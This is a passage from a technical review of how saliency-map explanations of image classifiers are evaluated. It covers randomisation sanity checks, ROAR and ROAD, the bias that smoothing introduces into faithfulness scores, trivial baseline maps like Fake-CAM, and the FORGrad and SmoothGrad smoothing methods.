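Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method used to debug a model should depend on that model. They worry that, on suitable tasks, this condition may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

### Noise lowers similarity, and randomisation leaves a lot intact

A low similarity score has its own problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, traced to noise. SSIM contains the factor

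$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Binder and colleagues prove that, with the patch means fixed and negative covariance excluded, zero covariance gives the lowest expected absolute SSIM. A method can therefore improve its result by adding noise. Speckled gradient maps benefit from this, while smooth maps are at a disadvantage.

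Binder and colleagues also found that cascading randomisation and removal tests rank methods differently. For the removal test, they used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. However, replacing regions with blur probably favours maps that follow edges, so the result isn't strong evidence that Guided Backpropagation is more faithful.

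They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes survive randomisation. The cascading test randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a lake's surface, the layers above can't either, and the lake should stay dark in the map.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are randomized. Suppose two equally large groups of activations differ in strength by a factor of ten, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total. The weaker group's total exceeds the stronger group's only about 3% of the time, according to their theorem. Bright areas of the map may therefore remain bright even though the network's output has changed completely.

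Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with their old values. A faithful map should change very little when randomisation has so little effect on the network.

They conclude that the test should only be used to check whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. This doesn't contradict the basic idea of Adebayo and colleagues, who had described their own work as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

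### Two attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two modifications to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the networks. It also randomises from the bottom up, which removes the trained features that would otherwise persist.

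Averaging made gradient-based methods' maps from before and after randomisation much more similar to each other, but had little effect on Guided Backpropagation. This supports the claim that noise had helped the gradients. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

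Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It computes the entropy $\xi$ of the histogram of a map's values and measures the relative increase once the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat{e}$ is the random network's map. The idea is that a random network should produce a less orderly map. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding.

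Like other entropy measures, this one does not depend on where the values are. If randomisation moved a bright blob from a cat to the sofa beside it, the score would be zero. Hedström and colleagues also included random maps as a control. These usually ranked last, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them.

They then measured how reliably each version of the test responds to large disturbances but not to small ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74, with many differences within the margin of error. Every attribution method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all of them passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

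### How researchers report the test now

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, reported a cascading weight randomisation test together with deletion and insertion scores. Their method is related to Grad-CAM but keeps more of the gradient's spatial detail. They used 60 brain MRI scans and repeated the randomisation five times, which shows how much the result depends on the random weights. The table gives the average absolute rank correlation between maps before and after randomisation for some of the methods. Lower values mean that the map changed more.

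| Method | Classifier head only | Down to block 6 | Down to block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

The classifier head, the final part of the network, turns features into class scores. Eigen-CAM summarises the activations of a convolutional layer without using any class score, so randomising the head can't change its map. The correlation of 1.000 rules the map out as an explanation of why the network chose one class over another.

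Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues go further and say Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM act like edge detectors, with maps that depend largely on image structure and not on what the model learned. The first column can't support this, because the convolutional layers still had their trained weights. Eigen-CAM's correlation fell to 0.387 once most of those layers were random, so its map does depend on learned features. The case against LayerCAM is stronger, since its correlation stayed above 0.5 at all three depths. LayerCAM had also been the best competing method at placing the map's brightest point inside the tumour, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues rightly treat this as weak evidence of a good explanation.

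The remaining correlations of around 0.3 are hard to interpret because an absolute correlation can't be negative, so its average is above zero even for unrelated maps. For two unrelated grids of 8 by 8 independent values, the size of the deepest layer here, the average is about 0.10. If the maps are so smooth that they contain only about 16 independent regions, it rises to about 0.21. Part of the similarity may therefore come from smoothness alone.

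At the deeper stages, the standard deviation across the five draws reached 0.14, larger than the differences among most of the methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore don't use the test to rank the methods that clearly respond to randomisation, a restriction that Binder and colleagues had recommended.

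## Can blurring a map raise its faithfulness score without adding information?

Blurring a map can raise its faithfulness score without adding information, at least when the test retrains the model. Song and colleagues blurred finished saliency maps without running the model again, and the scores improved in more than nine out of ten comparisons. But rough maps seem to do better on the ordinary deletion score, which is also a removal test.

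### How ROAR and ROAD work

In a deletion test, the output may fall only because the damaged images look strange to the model. ROAR (remove-and-retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to rule this out by training a new model on images with the same kind of damage:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, set the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, to zero.
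3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images, keeping their labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better.

ROAR doesn't use the original classifier after step 1. Its score depends on how well a new classifier can predict the labels from the remaining pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) interprets a steep fall in accuracy as a sign that the map found the features the model relies on, but the new classifier may rely on different features. For example, a faithful map for the Fisher vector model that recognised horses partly by a source tag would mark the tag. If we remove the tag from every picture, a new classifier can still recognise the horses by their shape, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues had warned that redundant features could mislead the test, although they didn't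 observe this in practice.

Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the holes are on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new classifier can predict the class from the holes, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

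The paper isolates this leak with an identity from information theory. Let $Y$ be the label, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $X'$ the altered image. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Then

$$I(X';Y) = I(X';Y \mid M) + I(M;Y) - I(M;Y \mid X')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new classifier can be. The test should measure only $I(X';Y \mid M)$, the label information in the remaining pixel values, but $I(M;Y)$ adds the label information in the shape of the mask. If every removed pixel has a special value, the altered image determines the mask. The term $I(M;Y \mid X')$ is then zero and offsets none of $I(M;Y)$.

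ROAD (remove-and-debias) makes the mask harder to recover by filling each removed pixel from its surroundings and adding a little noise. The two terms that involve the shape of the mask then nearly cancel. The paper found that retraining no longer changed the results significantly, so ROAD skips it and tests the original classifier, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

### Why blurring can't add information about the model

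Song and colleagues base their argument on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Anyone who has a saliency map can blur it without access to the model, so they can't learn anything about the model from the blurred copy that they couldn't have learned from the original.

More formally, let $X$ be the image, $A$ the original map and $\tilde{A}$ the processed one. Let $Z$ stand for everything on the model's side, meaning the trained classifier and the attribution method. If the processing uses only the map, and perhaps some random numbers, then

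$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

The condition on $X$ is necessary because a map usually depends on the image as well as the model. With the image fixed, the map varies only with the model. The same limit applies to the mask and the altered image, since ROAR computes both from the image and the map.

The inequality rules out only one explanation for a better ROAR score, that the blurred map contains new information about the model. It doesn't determine whether blurring raises or lowers the score, because the original and blurred maps lead to different sets of holes, and either set may remove more information about the label. It also doesn't imply that the blurred map ranks the pixels less accurately, because blurring could make existing information easier to use. A slight Gaussian blur can even be reversed in principle, in which case no information is lost.

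### A counterexample with two pixels

Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. Their example is an image with two independent pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is $X_1$, so $X_2$ doesn't help predict it. $Z$, the pixel that the model supposedly relies on, is 1 or 2 with equal probability.

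$Z$ can be read exactly from the original map, which is (2, 1) if $Z = 1$ and (1, 2) if $Z = 2$. ROAR removes the higher-ranked half of the image, which is one pixel. If $Z = 1$, only $X_2$ remains, so a new classifier can only guess and gets 50% accuracy. If $Z = 2$, the label remains in the image and the new classifier gets 100%. The average over the two cases is 75%.

Now replace the map with

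$$\tilde{A} = (A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two values of the original map always add up to 3, so the new map is always $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$. It contains no information about $Z$. But it always ranks $X_1$ first, so ROAR always removes the label and accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score.

In the example, the model relies on a pixel that doesn't predict the label. The faithful map marks that pixel and scores poorly under ROAR because a retrained model can still predict the label from the remaining pixels. The uninformative map scores better because it marks the pixel that does predict the label.

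This is only an existence proof. The processing rule isn't a blur, and it succeeds because its designer put the useful pixel first. A trained classifier would also be unlikely to rely on a coin flip unrelated to the label. Experiments are needed to find out whether blurring has a similar effect on real maps.

### Removing a block or scattered pixels

Before blurring any maps, Song and colleagues tested whether the shape of the removed area matters. They used CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, and compared two ways of removing pixels at random. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used the model. After retraining, the new classifiers had these accuracies:

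| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the random block is a far better "explanation" than the random scatter, though both contain no information about the model.

The gap comes from where the remaining pixels are. If we remove 90% of a 224-by-224 image at random, about 5,000 pixels remain, spread evenly over the picture. A 71-by-71 thumbnail has about as many, and that is often enough to recognise a bird. A rectangle that covers 90% of the image leaves only strips along the edges, while the bird is usually near the middle.

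The reverse tends to happen in a deletion test that replaces pixels with black, where scattered holes can do more damage than a block. A retrained network has been trained on thousands of images full of holes and can learn to ignore the artificial edges around them. The damage then depends on how much of the picture can be reconstructed from the remaining pixels, and scattered holes hide very little because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

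Blurring a speckled map moves it from the scattered case towards the block case. In a speckled map, the highest values are at isolated pixels. After blurring, a pixel ranks high only if its neighbours do too, so the top 30% of pixels form larger connected patches.

### What happened when the maps were blurred

Song and colleagues ran the main experiment on CUB-200 (birds) and two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) and SVHN (house numbers). They used ResNet50 for CUB-200 and ResNet18 networks for the small images. They compared maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and several related methods with simple baselines.

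They processed the finished maps in two ways. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel replaced each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. Max-pooling replaced each value with the largest value in the three-by-three square around it. They then removed 10%, 30% or 50% of each image, retrained, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. Nine maps, three datasets and three removal rates give 81 comparisons with the original maps for each processing method. ROAR alone required more than 1,200 trained networks.

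| Test | Gaussian blur improved the score | Max-pooling improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD, with retraining | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Improvement here means lower average accuracy. The 81 comparisons aren't independent, since the same map appears at three removal rates, and Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small. Still, the direction of the effect is very consistent. The effect was strongest on CUB-200.

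For their ROAD results, Song and colleagues filled in the removed pixels as ROAD does but retrained the network, which ROAD normally avoids. Blurred maps kept their advantage even with this less conspicuous filling, but the result doesn't show how blurring affects ROAD scores on the original network.

Filling in removed pixels from their surroundings may even help blurred maps. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the test removes only the middle one. Averaging its neighbours gives 0.3, which restores it exactly. But if the test removes a bird's whole head, the surroundings contain no eye or beak to restore it from. ROAD was designed to solve a different problem, which is that the shape of the mask can leak the label.

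Song and colleagues also compared the unprocessed maps with each other. Maps with lower total variation (TV) tended to get lower accuracy, and so better ROAR scores. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the differences in accuracy that a straight line based on TV accounts for:

| Share of image removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
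| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

TV therefore predicted most of the ROAR ranking, even though it can be computed without running the model. This correlation alone is weak evidence of a bias, because each line covers only about ten methods and the smoother methods might also be more faithful. The blurring experiment is more convincing because it smooths a given map without adding anything to it.

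Grad-CAM was the exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets. Its maps come from a coarse grid and are already smooth, so a slight blur hardly changes which pixels rank highest. This fits the explanation, because Grad-CAM should probably have benefited too if something else about the processing had improved the scores.

Two of the three datasets in the experiments contain images only 32 pixels wide, and all the networks are ResNets. Song and colleagues relied on the inequality instead of measuring information about the model directly. They revised the paper for a workshop in 2026 and still don't advise against ROAR. They recommend reporting TV next to the score so that readers can see how much of a method's lead might come from smoothness.

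The issue affects current comparisons such as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which scores several attribution methods with ROAD and with a test that deletes the least important pixels first. One method, DAVE, applies a Gaussian filter and a second smoothing filter to its maps by default, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad run in their standard form. If DAVE scores higher than the others, some of its lead could come from the filters. Applying the same filters to every method would show how much.

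### Trivial maps that beat masking scores

Some scores have a more basic flaw, because a map with almost no content can get a nearly perfect result. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this for two scores that were popular for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Both multiply the image by the map, so that bright areas of the map stay visible and dark areas turn black. Let $y$ be the model's confidence in the class for the full image and $o$ its confidence for the masked image. Average Drop is the mean over many images of

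$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, y - o)}{y}$$

and lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which $o$ is greater than $y$, and higher is better.

Poppi and colleagues built a map called Fake-CAM that is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where a single pixel is 0. The masked image is the original with one black pixel. They ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and compared it with real methods, of which Score-CAM was the strongest:

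| Network | Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.8 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.3 |

Poppi and colleagues tested Fake-CAM on six networks, and it had the best Average Drop on all of them. They say it also had the best Average Increase on all six, but in their figures this is true of only four, because Score-CAM did better on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Fake-CAM's Average Increase of around 45% isn't surprising, because blackening one corner pixel changes the confidence only slightly, and it goes up about half the time.

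Fake-CAM is also very smooth, with a TV of 2, but its advantage on these scores comes from leaving the whole image visible. A speckled map with values between 0.9 and 1 would probably do almost as well. Broad maps therefore score better on Average Drop, whether or not they are smooth. Blurring can still indirectly help a map with a few sharp peaks, because it lowers the peaks, and rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 then brightens everything else.

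Fake-CAM did much worse than the real methods on deletion, where lower is better. It scored 0.329 on VGG-16, compared with 0.088 to 0.116 for the others. Insertion was less reliable. Fake-CAM scored 0.357 on the same network, better than three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.196. All but one of the pixels in Fake-CAM's map have the same value, so its insertion score mostly reflects the arbitrary order in which the code restored them.

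Average Drop has since lost some credibility. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left both scores out of their November 2026 evaluation because of a known flaw and reported deletion and insertion instead.

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues tested three trivial maps: a copy of Fake-CAM, their near-constant map of 0.5, and a map of random values. The near-constant map had received an undeservedly high score on ADCC, the composite score that Poppi and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, so Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the composite and called the result ARCC. All three maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

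ROAD can give these maps low scores and still favour blurred ones. The version used here keeps the original network and compares removing the most important pixels with removing the least important ones, so a map has to rank the pixels usefully to score well. Two of the trivial maps have almost no ranking and the third has a random one, so all three fail. They can't be used to test for a bias towards blur, because that requires a smooth map with a real ranking.

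Domeniconi and colleagues also checked the scores against known answers. They placed simple shapes, such as circles and triangles, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape identified the class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. They then measured how well each score agreed with a map's similarity to the true outline or area of the shape. ARCC agreed best and Average Drop agreed worst.

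This supports ROAD and ARCC as general measures of quality, but it can't rule out a bias towards smoothness. The correct answer in this dataset is a connected shape with the same value at every pixel. A map that fills in the shape matches this answer better than a speckled map of the same region, even if the network relies on only some of the pixels. A score that favoured smooth maps would therefore probably agree well with the correct answer too.

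### Random blobs and random dots

To find out whether a score favours smooth maps, one can compare smooth and rough maps that are equally uninformative. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, did this as a check on FORGrad, a method that filters fine detail out of gradients. For the smooth maps, they drew a soft blob at a random position in an empty map. For the rough ones, they scattered the pixels of the blob at random over the whole map. They scored 1,000 maps of each kind on ImageNet images, with a plain gradient map for comparison:

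| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random dots | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Muzellec and colleagues use insertion minus deletion as their main measure of faithfulness and conclude that it has no apparent bias. Deletion favours scattered pixels and insertion favours connected regions, but the separate columns show that these effects don't cancel out. The dots score 0.067 better than the blob on deletion, while the blob scores only 0.008 better than the dots on insertion. The combined score therefore favours the rough map by 0.059.

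The table gives no error margins, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 1,000 scores would be about 0.009. The gap on deletion is more than seven times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap on insertion could easily be.

The remaining bias is fairly large, at more than a quarter of the distance between the random blob and the gradient map on the combined score. On deletion alone, random dots score within 0.011 of the gradient map, even though only the gradient map was computed from the model. A speckled map's good deletion score may therefore come mostly from the speckling.

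*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* found the same problem in pixel flipping, a deletion test on a fixed network. Three of the attribution methods it compared marked isolated pixels, as random masking does, while the other three marked adjoining ones. To separate the effect of isolation from the effect of the information in the pixels, it removed a random selection of the pixels that an attribution method had marked as important. It concluded that removing pixels lowers the model's output both because the pixels are isolated and because of the information they contain.

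*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion. They made gradient-based maps smoother by replacing the network layers that cause checkerboard noise. On average, insertion scores improved by 2.14%, but deletion scores got worse by 11.8%. They changed the network itself, so this wasn't a simple blur. They suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels than the modified one, which would also explain the worse deletion scores.

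The bias on μFidelity is larger. This score is the correlation, across random sets of removed pixels, between the drop in the model's output and the set's total importance in the map. Random dots reach 0.310, about 80% of the gradient map's score, while the random blob reaches only 0.140. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge that μFidelity is strongly biased towards fine detail. One possible reason is that the random sets differ in size. Removing more pixels usually lowers the output more, and if a map's values are spread evenly over the image, a larger set also contains more of its total importance. The output drop and the set's importance would then be correlated even if the map contained no information about the model.

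The control has a gap, though. It tests shape at random locations, and most random blobs miss the object. A blob that covers the object might gain much more on insertion. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, provide some evidence for this from video classifiers. They scored two maps made without the model, one that always marks the centre of the frame and one that is random. These are the values of insertion minus deletion on three video datasets, with Integrated Gradients for comparison:

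| Map | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |

Here the smooth centre map beats the random one every time, and on Something-Something V2 it gets about half the score of Integrated Gradients. But it has the advantage of being smooth and also of marking the place where people usually point the camera. Testing a blob at a random position, or dots concentrated near the centre, would separate the effects of smoothness and position. The models also process video in patches, so removing scattered patches may create fewer artificial edges than removing scattered pixels.

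Like Song and colleagues, Muzellec and colleagues filtered gradient-based maps after computing them, and insertion minus deletion rose for five of seven methods. They chose the filter strength to maximise this score, so we should expect some improvement. But their control suggests that the score doesn't favour smooth maps in general, so these gains need a different explanation from the one for ROAR.

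### Which scores favour smooth maps

The direction of the bias depends on the test, and for several common tests nobody in these studies has measured it.

| Score | Tends to favour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Smooth maps | Blurring improved 76 of 81 scores |
| ROAD with retraining | Smooth maps | Blurring improved 78 of 81 scores |
| ROAD on the original network | Untested | Trivial maps fail, but none was a smooth map with a real ranking |
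| Deletion with a constant replacement value | Rough maps | Random dots beat random blobs, 0.138 to 0.205 |
| Deletion with a blurred replacement | Untested | Scattered removal may do less damage, which would favour smooth maps |
| Insertion | Unclear, perhaps smooth maps | Random blobs led by only 0.008 |
| Insertion minus deletion | Rough maps at random locations | Random dots led by 0.059, but a central blob beat a random map on video |
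| μFidelity | Rough maps | Random dots beat random blobs, 0.310 to 0.140 |
| Average Drop and Average Increase | Broad maps | Fake-CAM came close to ideal scores |
| ARCC | Untested | It includes ROAD but also penalises maps that mark a large area |

If a smooth map beats a speckled one on ROAR, its smoothness may therefore be the whole reason. A win on deletion with black as the replacement value is better evidence that the smooth map marks the right pixels, because it probably won despite being smooth.

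## When does smoothing make a map more faithful?

Blurring a finished map can bring it closer to the truth, even though it can't add information about the model. If the map contains the right answer mixed with noise, a filter that removes some of the noise makes the answer easier to see.

### Averaging away noise

Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equally important to a model, and a map's estimates of their importance have independent random noise with standard deviation 1. Averaging the two estimates reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because averaging adds only the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter about equally.

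The assumption doesn't have to be exactly right. If the two true values differ by $d$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error at each pixel is $\sigma^2$ without the filter and

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

with it. Averaging therefore helps as long as $d$ is less than about $1.41\,\sigma$. It helps even more if the noise alternates between neighbours, as in a checkerboard, because the errors then cancel. If neighbouring pixels share the same error, averaging removes none of it.

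A gradient is an exact derivative, and computing it again gives the same speckle. The speckle can be noise only when the gradient is used to estimate something else, such as how the output responds to changes of a realistic size. To justify smoothing as a way to remove noise, one therefore needs evidence that the gradient's fine detail predicts those responses poorly.

### Where the fine detail comes from

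Muzellec and colleagues, who developed the FORGrad filter, followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50 and found that fine detail increased sharply at the max-pooling steps, which shrink a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the way back, the whole gradient for each window goes to the pixel that had the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling shares the gradient evenly, and a network that used it had much less fine detail. An untrained ResNet50 had about the same pattern as the trained one, so the detail comes largely from the architecture. In a VGG16, moving the pooling window by two or more pixels at a time (striding) also added fine detail.

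Detail caused by the architecture can still be accurate, because a tiny change to any pixel other than the largest in a max-pooling window has no effect on the output. Larger changes can have an effect. Suppose a window contains the values 0.50 and 0.49. The gradient assigns all the credit to the first pixel, but blacking out that pixel lowers the maximum by only 0.01, while raising the second pixel by 0.1 raises the maximum by 0.09. For changes of this size, sharing the credit between the two pixels is more accurate than using the exact gradient.

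To check whether filtering damages the gradient, Muzellec and colleagues used it to predict the output for a slightly changed image:

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla_\sigma f(x)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the change, and $\nabla_\sigma f$ is the gradient without detail finer than a cut-off $\sigma$. Even heavily filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the original. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave clearly larger errors.

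For a symmetric filter, $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla_\sigma f$ is the same whether you filter the gradient or the change $\varepsilon$. The result therefore means that fine detail in the tested changes had little effect on the output. The network could still respond strongly to other fine patterns, such as those in adversarial examples.

### What FORGrad gains, and on which score

FORGrad removes everything above a cut-off frequency. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method, by maximising insertion minus deletion on 1,280 ImageNet images. They then measured the same score on 1,280 other images. They also tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. These are the results for ResNet50, where higher is better:

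| Method | No filter | Finished map filtered | Gradient filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

RISE scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered plain gradient took less than one second. Filtering the finished map, which doesn't require running the model again, accounted for all of the plain gradient's gain and about two thirds of SmoothGrad's.

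If the cut-off was chosen because it gives the best score, a better score is weaker evidence that the map is more faithful. If the improvement holds on new images, the filter didn't merely fit the quirks of the first set. The score itself could still be biased, because that bias would affect both sets equally.

Some of the other checks also support the filter. The μFidelity score, which was not used to choose the cut-off, hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Since μFidelity strongly favours fine detail, one would expect a larger drop if the filter had removed only useful information. The gains were also smaller on a vision transformer, where the plain gradient's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. One would expect this if the filter mainly repairs damage from max-pooling, which the transformer does not use.

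The gains look weaker when insertion and deletion are separated. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test with random noise as the replacement value:

| Method | Deletion, before → after | Insertion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
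| Guided Backpropagation | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.39 |

Almost all of the improvement came from insertion, while deletion mostly got slightly worse. SmoothGrad's gain on the combined score fell from 0.14 to 0.03, so most of that gain depended on the replacement value. The plain gradient kept its gain of about 0.1.

The random-blob control doesn't settle whether smoothness alone explains the gains on insertion, because the blobs in a filtered gradient map tend to fall on the object. FORGrad probably makes plain gradients a better guide to the pixels a convolutional network's prediction depends on. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from better information and how much from the shape of the map.

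### Averaging over nearby images

SmoothGrad averages the maps of nearby images instead of neighbouring pixels. Yeh and colleagues analyse a general version,

$$\Phi_k(f, x) = \int \Phi(f, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

where the kernel $k(x,z)$ says how much weight each nearby image $z$ gets. They prove that the sensitivity of the averaged explanation is never higher than the weighted average of the original sensitivities around $x$.

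They also give an example in which averaging makes an explanation more faithful. The input space of a function of $a$ and $b$ is divided into narrow stripes, and within each stripe the output depends on only one input. At the point (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ seems irrelevant. But raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 crosses several stripes and raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient averaged over a large region is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2 for this increase of 4 in $b$.

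For infidelity, the average squared error of a map's predictions, the guarantee comes with conditions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\, k(x,z)\, dz$$

The constant $C_1$ is small when the difference between the model's responses to perturbations at $x$ and at its neighbours is small relative to the errors in the neighbours' explanations. $C_2$ is smaller the more those errors cancel. It is 1 if every neighbour's explanation makes the same error, and about $1/n$ if the $n$ errors are independent with mean zero.

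If $C_2 \le 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, the averaged explanation is at least as faithful as the neighbouring explanations are on average. For example, if $C_1 = 0.04$, $C_2$ can be at most 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the bound is useful only when $C_1$ is below one quarter, because its denominator, $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, is otherwise zero or negative. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs, so they are hard to check for a real network.

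In their experiments, the benefit of smoothing shrank as the images became more complex. SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of gradient × input from 2.38 to 1.89 on MNIST, from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10, and only from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. An explanation optimised directly for low infidelity reached 0.04 on ImageNet, so most of the error there could be removed, but not by averaging.

The size of the neighbourhood also affects faithfulness. When Yeh and colleagues widened it on MNIST, infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, while sensitivity kept falling. Tuning a method only for low sensitivity would therefore lead it to average over too wide a neighbourhood.

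They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained one network to recognise a bird or a frog from its picture and another to rely on a caption beside the picture, then asked 16 people whether each network used the picture or the caption. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy was 47% with the plain gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 88% with the explanation that minimised infidelity. The study is small, but it suggests that a map with moderately lower infidelity can still be useless for an important question, such as which input a network relies on.

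*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites both the guarantee by Yeh and colleagues and work by Bansal and colleagues in which averaging explanations over a region drastically reduced faithfulness. The two are compatible because the guarantee fails when the model itself changes quickly between nearby images.

### Total variation and soundness

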